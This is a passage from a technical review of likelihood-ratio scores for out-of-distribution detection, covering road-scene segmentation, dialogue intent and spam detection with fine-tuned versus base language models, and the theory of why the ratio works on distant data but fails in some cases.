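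Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, leave the segmentation network unchanged and train a small module on its internal features, using pasted objects. The module adds less than 1% to the network's parameters. It has one output for outliers, p̃_out, and one for known objects in general, p̃_in. With high values meaning ID, the score for a pixel is

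LLR(x) = log p̃_in(x) + max_k F_k(x) − log p̃_out(x),

where F_k is the segmentation network's own score for class k.

The team compared the full method with its parts on two sets of road scenes. OOD pixels are the positive class, so a false positive is an ordinary pixel that the detector flags. The table gives the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector finds 95% of the OOD pixels. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve.

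| Score | Road Anomaly: average precision | Road Anomaly: false positives | Lost and Found: average precision | Lost and Found: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 0.648 | 28.3% | 0.150 | 40.7% |
| Outlier output only | 0.885 | 13.6% | 0.635 | 3.8% |
| Combined score | 0.929 | 9.0% | 0.790 | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from having outlier data at all, but the combination clearly adds something, especially for the small obstacles in Lost and Found. Averaged over four benchmarks, the best version by false positives beat the previous best method by 3.71 points of average precision. (The abstract gives 5.74, which doesn't match the results table.)

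The score is a likelihood ratio only by analogy. Multiplying the two inlier terms assumes that they are independent, although both are computed from the same features, and the product of two densities is not generally a density. In the version with ordinary logits, the derivation also drops the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σ_j exp(F_j), because it does not change which class has the maximum. But this term differs from pixel to pixel, so dropping it changes how pixels rank. Without it, the inlier term is a raw logit instead of a class probability, which may well help detection, since the size of the logits carries information that class probabilities lose.

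*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* stays closer to a real ratio, at least at the start. It estimates the ratio with a binary classifier, as in the earlier work on whole images, but trains it on the features of ordinary and pasted pixels. The authors worry that such a classifier becomes too confident about features unlike anything in its training data. Their version therefore outputs two amounts of evidence, e_in and e_out, and scores a pixel by

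(e_in + 1) / (e_out + 1).

When there is plenty of evidence, this behaves like an ordinary ratio. With no evidence for OOD, it equals 100 when the evidence for ID is 99, and 1.5 when the evidence for ID is 0.5. The log-ratio should therefore stay near zero where training data are scarce.

The paper illustrates the benefit of the cautious estimator with two known Gaussians, N(−0.4, 1) for ID and N(0.4, 1) for OOD. Far from both means, the standard classifier gives confident answers, which the paper calls overconfident extrapolation. But the confidence is correct in this example, because the true log-ratio is −0.8x, so a point at x = 6 is about 120 times as probable under the OOD distribution. The cautious estimator estimates this ratio less accurately. Its caution makes sense only because the pasted objects are a poor copy of the real OOD data, so an accurate ratio against them is not the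 goal.

The cautious classifier does help on road scenes. Over five benchmarks, it averaged 90.91% average precision and 2.50% false positives, compared with 87.41% and 4.41% for a standard classifier with the same features and network layout. The largest gain came on photographs of real boxes and pallets lying on roads, where false positives fell from 6.63% to 1.20%. These objects differ considerably from the pasted COCO objects.

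The paper calls its 2.50% average the lowest among current methods, but the averages in its table cover different benchmarks for different methods. On the four benchmarks listed for both the new method and a rival called UNO, the rates average 2.8% for the new method and 2.4% for UNO, which trained on more street scenes and a wider range of outlier objects. The new method also tends to miss the tyres of unknown vehicles and parts of trailers, because the known vehicles in Cityscapes have similar parts.

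## Using likelihood ratios with language models

Language models suit likelihood-ratio methods because they already compute log p(x). Their training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the text, so standard software returns both terms of the score. As with images, the hard part is choosing the comparison model. Researchers first used a model trained on noisy text and later a general pretrained language model.

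### Random words as the background

Dialogue systems sort each request into a known intent, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather, and must also detect requests that fit none. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, adapted Ren and colleagues' background model to this task. They gave each word in the training sentences a 0.5 probability of being replaced, then trained a small recurrent network on the result.

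They tested the score on two datasets, SNIPS and ROSTD. SNIPS has seven intents, some of which they held out as OOD. For ROSTD, annotators looked at examples of the known intents and wrote sensible English requests outside them, such as asking the system to make coffee. Other annotators checked each request, and about 4,590 remained.

The choice of replacement words matters because the vocabulary has about 11,500 words, whereas DNA has four letters. The team drew replacements uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency. In ROSTD's training sentences, which contain roughly 209,000 words, a word that occurs once is about 18 times as likely to be drawn under uniform noise as under noise proportional to frequency. Uniform noise therefore trains the background model to assign higher probability to rare words, which shifts the likelihood ratio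 of sentences containing them towards OOD.

In the table, false alarms are the share of ordinary requests that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD requests.

| Score | SNIPS: AUROC | ROSTD: AUROC | ROSTD: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.817 | 0.954 | 18.9% |
| Ratio, uniform noise | 0.900 | 0.947 | 36.7% |
| Ratio, frequency noise | 0.940 | 0.936 | 42.2% |
| Ratio, square-root noise | 0.927 | 0.964 | 20.1% |
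| Likelihood, using intent labels | 0.852 | 0.974 | 10.9% |
| Ratio, using intent labels, square-root noise | 0.942 | 0.982 | 7.4% |

The likelihood ratio clearly outperformed the corresponding likelihood on SNIPS. On ROSTD without labels, two of the three kinds of noise lowered the AUROC and all three raised the false alarm rate, which contradicts the statement by Gangal and colleagues that the ratio always outperforms the likelihood. Frequency noise worked best on SNIPS and worst on ROSTD, and a user without OOD examples would have no way to know which case applies.

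The last two rows use a generative classifier, a language model that takes the intent as an extra input. It learns p(x | intent). Summing this over all intents, weighted by how common each one is, gives p(x). On ROSTD, adding intent labels helped more than adding the background model.

### A pretrained model as the background

In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without any In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2021) compared several background models and found that a generic pretrained language model was a better choice than one trained on noisy text. However, they preferred a method that doesn't use a likelihood ratio.

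Their method starts from DistilBERT, a network of 66 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. Further training pulls the vectors towards cluster centres, while contrastive learning pulls together two slightly different encodings of the same sentence and pushes different sentences apart. The method then fits a single Gaussian to the ID vectors and ranks sentences by their Mahalanobis distance from its mean. It scored 0.997 on ROSTD and 0.976 on SNIPS without intent labels, although the team tuned the number of clusters on validation data that included OOD sentences.

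The journal version, *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels* (2022), reports that this approach significantly outperforms likelihood-based methods, including the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) and the original GPT-2. That result made the ratio seem not worth pursuing for text.

### Dividing a fine-tuned model by its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tried the same ratio with much larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The procedure is short:

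1. Take a pretrained language model, the base model.
2. Fine-tune a copy on ID text with ordinary next-word prediction. This is the in-distribution model, and it needs no class labels.
3. Run each new text through both models and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word pieces that the models predict.
4. Subtract the base model's total from the fine-tuned model's total.
5. Flag the text as OOD if the difference falls below a threshold.

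This is the usual sum of log-ratios over positions, with the fine-tuned model p_ft in the numerator and the base model p_base in the denominator.

Zhang and colleagues put the base model in the numerator, so their score has the opposite sign. Many libraries return the average loss per token, which must be multiplied by the number of predicted tokens to get the negative log-likelihood of the whole text. Without this step, the score is normalised by length and can rank texts differently.

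The team used LoRA for most of the fine-tuning, which freezes the base model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained for 10 to 20 passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest evaluation loss. Anyone who already has a fine-tuned model and access to its base model can skip this training.

Human language is a small part of the set of all possible strings, and text from the training domain is a small part of human language. Plain likelihood is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform denominator, which assumes that OOD inputs are random strings. The argument for using the base model as the denominator is that OOD inputs are usually other human language, as when people send the wrong thing to a legal assistant, and a model trained on trillions of words approximates human language reasonably well. The base model has probably seen legal text too, but this alone does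 no more harm than the ID images did in the mixed comparison sets.

Because probabilities sum to one, fine-tuning that raises the total probability of text in one domain lowers the total for all other text. A particular OOD text may still not lose probability, and one close to the training domain may well gain some. As with the image models, starting from the same weights should help the two models' errors cancel.

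### Distant text and the length confound

The experiment on distant text used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, as the ID data. It followed the setup of *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), which detects OOD text by its distance from the ID data in the vector space of a pretrained encoder. The table shows results for three of the seven OOD datasets, with the two likelihood scores computed using Llama-7B.

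| OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RTE (short passages for testing inference) | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

A score of 0.008 means that plain likelihood ranks almost every film-review sentence above almost every newsgroup post. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to text length. Each token adds a negative number to the log-likelihood, so long texts get low totals whatever they are about. Suppose a newsgroup post has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.5, and a review sentence has 20 tokens with an average of −5. The post is far more predictable per token, but its total is −750, while the sentence's total is −100.

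The ratio can correct this. If fine-tuning raises the post's log-probability by 0.3 per token and lowers the sentence's by 0.2, the LLRs are +90 and −4. But the ratio is also a sum over tokens, so differences in length can make it seem more effective than it is. If fine-tuning raised both texts' log-probabilities by 0.1 per token, the per-token change would not distinguish them. The post would still score +30 and the sentence +2, and a threshold between those scores would separate the two datasets.

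The SST-2 result is therefore weak evidence that the ratio responds to meaning. Simply reversing the sign of the likelihood would score 0.992 on the same test. The IMDB result is stronger evidence, because whole reviews are much longer than single sentences and the ratio still separates them from the posts. The paper does not test texts of matched length.

Controlling for text length can change how well a detector appears to work. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) compared normal and anomalous texts before and after matching their lengths. On SMS spam, a score based on how a model's internal representations of a text spread out and drift between layers had an AUROC of 0.919 before matching and 0.530, barely better than chance, afterward. That score isn't a likelihood ratio, but any score that adds up contributions from tokens should be checked in the same way.

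### Closely related text

The near-OOD tests used three sets of requests to dialogue systems. Zhang and colleagues reran earlier methods on their own data splits to make the comparison fair. The last column gives results for a method by Podolskiy and colleagues that uses intent labels and Mahalanobis distance.

| AUROC | Likelihood, Llama-7B | Ratio, Llama-7B | Ratio, Llama-13B | Gangal and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | With intent labels |
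|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

The ratio is the best method without labels on all three datasets in the table, but its lead is less secure than the table suggests. On ROSTD, where the ratio scores 0.994, Jin and colleagues had reported 0.997 for their own method and 0.998 for an off-the-shelf sentence encoder without fine-tuning. ROSTD is probably too easy a dataset to distinguish between good detectors.

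The SNIPS result comes from a single choice of held-out intents, weather requests and restaurant bookings. The two earlier papers averaged over five random choices, and the contrastive method's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.010. The ratio's lead of 0.030 is larger than that, but the gap could differ with other held-out intents.

CLINC150, the hardest of the three, has 150 intents, and its OOD requests fall outside all of them. The method that uses labels does much better on it, with an FPR@95 of 0.092 against 0.384 for the Llama-7B ratio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that so many classes give a method with labels more information. The fine-tuned model learns only what the training requests sound like in general, and a request for an unsupported service can sound exactly like them.

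The paper attributes the reversal of the GPT-2 result to larger models. That is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of model size. The paper doesn't report a GPT-2 likelihood ratio on the same splits, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference.

### Spam

A detector that needs no labels is a natural choice for a spam filter trained only on legitimate messages. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on the legitimate messages in four collections. For the results in the last column, they also fine-tuned the comparison model on spam.

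| AUROC | Likelihood | Ratio with the base model | Ratio with a spam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The ratio improves detection from poor to good on the two email collections at the bottom. On SMS messages, where detection was already good without the ratio, using it lowers performance, and its score falls further, to 0.810, with Llama-13B.

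The paper's explanation is that SMS spam contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters, which violates the assumption that OOD text is natural language. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If both models assign a garbled word a probability of one in a million, the word subtracts 13.8 from the log-likelihood but nothing from the LLR, so the ratio cancels the feature that distinguished the message. SpamAssassin messages contain email headers and other formatted data, which would have a similar effect.

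Length may matter at least as much as misspelling. In Saghir's sample of the same SMS collection, spam messages averaged 2.3 times as many tokens as legitimate ones, which lowers their total log-likelihood and helps plain likelihood detect them by length rather than content. When the lengths were matched, spam was more predictable per token than legitimate messages under a small pretrained model, and flagging the less predictable texts as spam gave an AUROC of only 0.298. This result casts doubt on misspelling as a full explanation but doesn't refute it, because the model was much smaller than Llama and wasn't fine-tuned on legitimate messages.

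The last column shows that the results depend heavily on the denominator. When the comparison model is trained on actual spam, the ratio is close to perfect on every collection. But the method is then a spam classifier, and should be compared with ordinary classifiers trained on both kinds of message. A support vector machine, a much simpler method, scored 0.997 on the SMS data.

### Questions a model should not answer

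A model fine-tuned on mathematics may still try to answer a question about geography. When Zhang and colleagues asked such a model whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it answered that 30 states have them, calculated that this was 60% of 50, converted the percentage back to 30, and gave 30 as the number of plants. Short questions contain little text to score, so the researchers proposed generating an answer first and scoring it along with the question.

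For a question q and an answer a sampled from the fine-tuned model, there are four possible scores:

- Question: log p_ft(q) − log p_base(q)
- Answer: log p_ft(a) − log p_base(a), with the answer as a text on its own
- Both: log p_ft(q, a) − log p_base(q, a)
- Answer given question: log p_ft(a | q) − log p_base(a | q), which equals the third score minus the first

The experiments used versions of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics, law and medicine. The OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter models:

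| ID questions | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MATH | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
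| PubMedQA (medicine) | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tables, the answer score does best in only three of 18 tests, all on law, which contradicts their statement that it consistently outperforms the others. The 18 include tests with a second mathematics dataset, GSM8K, and a larger mathematics model. The score for the answer given the question does best in nine tests, all on mathematics, and the score for the question alone does best, narrowly, in the three on medicine. The score for the question and answer together does best in the remaining three, though it ties in one of them.

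The answer score has the mildest failures. Its lowest AUROC in the 18 tests is 0.496, while each of the other scores falls to 0.21 or below in at least one test. A user who has to choose a score without OOD examples could reasonably pick the answer score for that reason.

The last score fails because it measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to a question rather than how familiar the question is. The fine-tuned model wrote the answer, so the score averaged over its possible answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_ft(· | q) to p_base(· | q), which is never negative, whether the question is ID or OOD. If fine-tuning changed the model's responses to unfamiliar questions more than its responses to familiar ones, the ranking reverses. On law questions against PIQA, it reverses almost completely.

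Another reason the question score may fail on mathematics is that fine-tuning for question answering often trains a model to predict only the answers. In that case p_ft(q) does not model the ID questions, so it is the wrong numerator for the ratio.

### Text detectors from 2026

Three detectors from 2026 use a model's internal vectors instead of its token probabilities. None of the papers compares its method with a likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model, so we can't tell from their results whether that ratio is out of date.

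*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful prompts as OOD and safe prompts as ID. The method encodes each prompt with three sentence encoders, measures its position relative to its nearest neighbours in a collection of safe prompts, and flags combinations of measurements that are unusual for safe text. Some of the measurements use neighbours from the batch under test, so a prompt's score depends partly on the other prompts in that batch.

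They report an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, against 75.2% for the best baseline. But the safe examples are instructions to AI assistants, so the result may partly reflect the difference between instructions and tweets. They dismiss the ratio of Zhang and colleagues as computationally prohibitive and object that it assumes the base model covers all anomalies. The SMS results support the second objection. The first seems too strong, since a system that already runs a fine-tuned model would need only one additional pass through the base model per text. Their baselines include one kind of ratio, the relative Mahalanobis score.

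*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of detectors that average a text's token vectors. In its toy example, every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about zero, so these detectors can't tell them apart. The paper's method learns which tokens to weight more heavily, then measures a distance similar to Mahalanobis distance.

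The method cut the average FPR@95 from 27.8% to 4.7% with a summarisation model trained on BBC articles. Translation was much harder, with a best average of 70.4%. The baselines included perplexity (a length-normalised likelihood) and, in the tests with some outlier data, relative Mahalanobis distance.

Saghir studies features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, and finds that useful features can still give a backward score. On length-matched hate speech, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, while distance from the normal texts, computed with the same features, scored 0.444, which is worse than chance. The centre of the hateful texts was farther from the reference point, but these texts were more tightly clustered, so many of them lay closer to that point than ordinary texts did. Likelihood fails for much the same reason when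 a narrow Gaussian lies inside a wide one.

A simpler score, the distance to the nearest ID texts in the model's final layer, beat the layer-to-layer features on all six topic and intent datasets. It reached 0.921 on ROSTD, 0.806 on SNIPS and 0.668 on CLINC150. These figures are well below the Llama ratio's, but they come from a 0.6-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, on different splits and with matched text lengths. Saghir's other comparisons include perplexity and the energy score.

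## Why the ratio works well on distant data

Likelihood ratios tend to do best on inputs that have little in common with the training data, such as house numbers for a model trained on images of animals and vehicles, or film reviews for a model trained on newsgroup posts. An identity for the average score accounts for most of this success, and for the exceptions, which include near-total failures on some very strange images.

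### The average score on any data

Let q be the distribution that a set of test inputs comes from, which could be the ID distribution, house numbers or anything else. Inserting q(x) into both halves of the ratio gives

LLR(x) = log [q(x) / p_comp(x)] − log [q(x) / p_in(x)].

The average of log [q(x) / p(x)] over inputs from q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p). In words, it is the log-probability that model p loses per input, on average, compared with a perfect model of q. When this loss is small, p covers the data well. Averaging both terms gives

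mean LLR over q = KL(q ‖ p_comp) − KL(q ‖ p_in).

The mean is therefore negative when the comparison model covers the inputs better than the in-distribution model does, and positive when it covers them worse. This holds even if both models are inaccurate.

The average log-likelihood is instead −KL(q ‖ p_in) − H(q). The entropy H(q) is the average of −log q(x), and measures how unpredictable the inputs are even to a perfect model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) attributes the reversed rankings to this term, because low entropy raises a dataset's average log-likelihood whatever its images show. In the earlier example of a narrow Gaussian inside a wide one, the narrow OOD data's poor fit to the model lowers their average by 1.81 relative to the ID data, and their lower entropy raises it by 2.30, which together give the 0.495 by which they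 outscored the ID data. The entropy cancels in the ratio because it appears once with each sign.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms on images, since entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but the Glow results of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough split. As calculated earlier, a model trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 0.33 bits per dimension more to encode SVHN than a model trained on SVHN does. If each model's result on its own dataset is used as an estimate of that dataset's entropy, CIFAR-10 has 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.41 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN. Subtracting the 0.33 leaves the observed gap of about 1.08. These estimates are only upper limits on the entropies, but the entropy difference would have to be far smaller for entropy not to be the larger term.

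Kim and Yoon (*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, 2026) raised the entropy of SVHN directly by adding Gaussian noise to the images. Under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of plain likelihood was very low without noise and approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or less than three of the 256 intensity levels. Noise this faint is barely visible, but it also makes the images less like anything the model has learned. The divergence may therefore rise along with the entropy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

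Entropy probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs never overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers zero density and the reversal could not happen. Imperfect model fit must therefore also contribute. The entropy term can also help a detector when the OOD data are more complex than the training data, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Resultant* that many corrected scores do worse than plain likelihood on such pairs.

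### Why the difference usually has the right sign

A model of animals and vehicles fits house numbers poorly, and the comparison model may too. Detection depends on the difference between the two models' losses, and taking that difference cancels the errors both models make on shared low-level structure.

Further experiments by Schirrmeister and colleagues show how strongly the likelihood depends on this shared structure. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated the probability of each difference from a 100-bin histogram, and summed the log-probabilities over the image. This crude score does not model objects, yet its rank correlation with the likelihood from a full Glow was above 0.83. For a small Glow limited to separate 8 × 8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95.

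The networks' likelihoods are much less correlated for larger structures. Across Glow networks trained on different datasets, the contributions from the final, object-level scale had an average correlation of only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the total likelihoods.

The agreement on low-level structure depends partly on the architecture. Convolutional networks such as the standard Glow process small neighbourhoods first, which biases them towards local patterns. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, the likelihoods from the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST networks were no longer positively correlated, with a correlation of −0.2. The fully connected network was a much worse density model of Fashion-MNIST, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9 for the convolutional one, but its plain likelihood detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.15.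 This is another reason to give both models in a ratio the same architecture.

The ratio works well on distant data because what the model learned from its training data fails in many parts of the image at once. A model of CIFAR-10 predicts the rest of a car from its wheels, or fur from the fur around it, better than a model without that knowledge. This knowledge is useless everywhere in an image of a house number. Zhang and colleagues showed this directly with their neighbourhood model, finding that seeing the whole image helped with CIFAR-10 photographs but hardly at all with house numbers.

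Even a small difference in the log-ratio at each position can add up to a reliable signal. Suppose the log-ratio at each position has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.05 lower for OOD images. One position alone would give an AUROC of 0.514. Over the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, the average totals differ by 154, while the standard deviation of each total grows only with the square root of the number of positions, to about 55. The AUROC is then 0.975. This calculation treats positions as independent, but neighbouring pixels are correlated, so real totals vary more and the improvement is smaller.

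Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a bound that does not need independence. They derived it to show when plain likelihood fails on most inputs and not only on average, but it applies equally to the ratio. If the mean scores of ID and OOD inputs differ by μ in the right direction, and the variances of the two scores add up to σ², then

AUROC ≥ 1 − σ²/μ².

In the example this guarantees only 0.74. A gap ten times as large as σ would guarantee 0.99 for any distribution of scores.

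### When neither model covers the data

The explanation so far assumes that the comparison model fits the OOD data reasonably well. If neither model does, the mean LLR is the difference between two large losses and can have either sign.

The likelihood ratio can fail badly on distant data, even with two simple Gaussians. Let the in-distribution model be N(0, 1) and the comparison model N(1, 1), so that LLR(x) = ½ − x. An input at 100 scores −99.5, and the detector rejects it. An input at −100 scores +100.5, far above the ID average of 0.5, and the detector accepts it with high confidence. Both inputs are 100 standard deviations from the in-distribution mean, but the second scores high because it is slightly further from the comparison model than from the in-distribution model.

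Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state a condition that rules this out: the comparison model should cover the OOD data about as well as it covers the ID data, or better. Under that condition, the ID mean exceeds the OOD mean by at least

KL(OOD ‖ p_in) − KL(ID ‖ p_in),

which is positive whenever the in-distribution model fits its own data better than it fits the OOD data. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the input at 100 shows. Unfortunately, nobody can check it without samples of the OOD data, and distance from the training set does nothing to ensure it.

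A background model trained on corrupted images can easily violate the condition. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) retested the method of Ren and colleagues with models trained on CIFAR-10, using held-out CIFAR-10 images as the ID inputs.

| AUROC of the ratio, CIFAR-10 against | Glow | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (images of a single colour) | 0.001 | 0.223 |
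| MNIST | 0.002 | 0.825 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.004 | 0.783 |
| SVHN | 0.479 | 0.050 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.732 | 0.333 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.832 | 0.593 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With Glow, the ratio ranks almost every handwritten digit and blank image above almost every real CIFAR-10 photograph. This is probably because the background model has learned to predict speckles everywhere, so it assigns flat areas an even lower likelihood than the in-distribution model does. The wide comparison model in the earlier Gaussian example failed for the same reason. It lost 2.90 on the narrow OOD data, while the in-distribution model lost 1.81.

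At the other extreme, results on random noise conflict, although it should be the easiest case for a background model trained on noise. Choi and colleagues got a perfect score, but Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, got 0.008 using a background-model ratio with a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. The background model was trained only on photographs in which a minority of pixels were random, so an image made entirely of noise is well outside its training data too. Which model's likelihood drops more probably depends on details of the networks and their training.

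Success on one distant pair of datasets is weak evidence of success on another. Kim and Yoon tested a background-model ratio with ResFlow, a different kind of normalizing flow. The ratio scored 0.851 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, but only 0.446 for a model trained on faces and tested against SVHN.

Choi and colleagues also changed the brightness of the OOD images without changing their content, which the original experiments had not done. They used VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of faces as the OOD images. When the background model was trained on images with randomly corrupted pixels, the AUROC rose from 0.010 at a fifth of the faces' normal brightness to 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 at 1.8 times normal. When it was trained on blurred images, the AUROC instead fell from 0.941 for the darkest faces to 0.004 for the brightest. A face is equally unlike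 an animal or a vehicle at every brightness, so these changes must come from how well each model covers dark or bright images.

Broader comparison data should make the condition easier to meet, and the results of Osada and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested five earlier scores on CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, with OOD sets ranging from faces and furnished rooms to noise of varying coarseness. Only the ratio against a model of general images stayed above 0.60 on every set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its lowest result was 0.620, on living rooms, so it never failed outright but was not always a good detector.

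### The compressor on a dozen datasets

Serrà and colleagues ran the widest published test of a likelihood ratio on distant images in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, using a lossless compressor as the comparison model. They assume a form of coverage, namely that the compressor will do better than the trained model on unfamiliar inputs, whether simple or complex. The table gives their results with the FLIF compressor for models trained on CIFAR-10.

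| OOD data | Likelihood: Glow | Likelihood: PixelCNN++ | Ratio: Glow | Ratio: PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
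| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| TrafficSign (road signs) | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 test images (control) | 0.564 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.514 |

With Glow, detection on simple images improves from 0.001 to 1.000 for MNIST and from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN. A compressor handles such images best, including the flat images and digits on which the background model failed.

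The ratio also helps on road signs, whose likelihoods were not reversed. With Glow, likelihood alone scored 0.609, and compressed length alone, counting longer files as OOD, scored 0.356. The difference between the two scored 0.931. Both mostly measure how complex an image is, so subtracting one from the other removes that shared part and reveals differences that complexity had obscured.

The control row would ideally be 0.5 throughout, but it differs because the ID scores come from training images, as described earlier. With Glow, this flaw affects the ratio (0.618) more than likelihood alone (0.564), probably because the ratio removes much of the variation in complexity that would otherwise hide the effect.

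A rough correction is possible if all the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Let A be the published AUROC for an OOD dataset, B the control, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The AUROC against new CIFAR-10 images would then be

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B)).

For Glow with the ratio, this correction lowers the SVHN score only from 0.950 to about 0.91 and leaves the MNIST score near 1, so the large gains remain. The CIFAR-100 score falls from 0.736 to about 0.63. The TinyImageNet score falls from 0.716 to about 0.61, while likelihood alone scores about 0.60 with the same correction, so the ratio's apparent gain on TinyImageNet almost disappears.

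The PixelCNN++ results need almost no correction, since their control is 0.514. They show essentially no gain on CIFAR-100 (0.526 to 0.535) and a loss on TinyImageNet (0.642 to 0.589). So the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 with Glow is poor evidence that a compressor helps detect new kinds of objects in similar photographs. The datasets also share a few classes, so some of the objects aren't new.

Tests by other groups on held-out images show the same pattern. With Glow and the JPEG2000 compressor, Serrà and colleagues reported 0.974 on SVHN, 0.701 on CelebA and 0.875 on TinyImageNet. Osada and colleagues used the same compressor with their own flow model and got 0.941, 0.528 and 0.360. The score on SVHN's house numbers stayed high, while the other two fell much more. The networks and training differed, so the flaw may not account for the whole drop.

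Faces and rooms show that distant data is not always easy to detect. Using Glow with JPEG2000, Choi and colleagues scored 0.381 on CelebA and 0.388 on LSUN scenes. With PNG, they scored 0.697 and 0.759. These images show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but they are about as detailed as CIFAR-10 photographs, so a compressor that does better mainly on smooth, repetitive images has little advantage on them.

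## Why the ratio is weak on near data

Near data are hard for a likelihood ratio even when the background cancels perfectly, because most of the semantic content also resembles the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 has dogs but no wolves, and CIFAR-100 has wolves. A wolf photographed in a field has fur, four legs and pointed ears, so a model trained on pictures of dogs predicts nearly all of the image well.

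### Few parts change, but the spread stays

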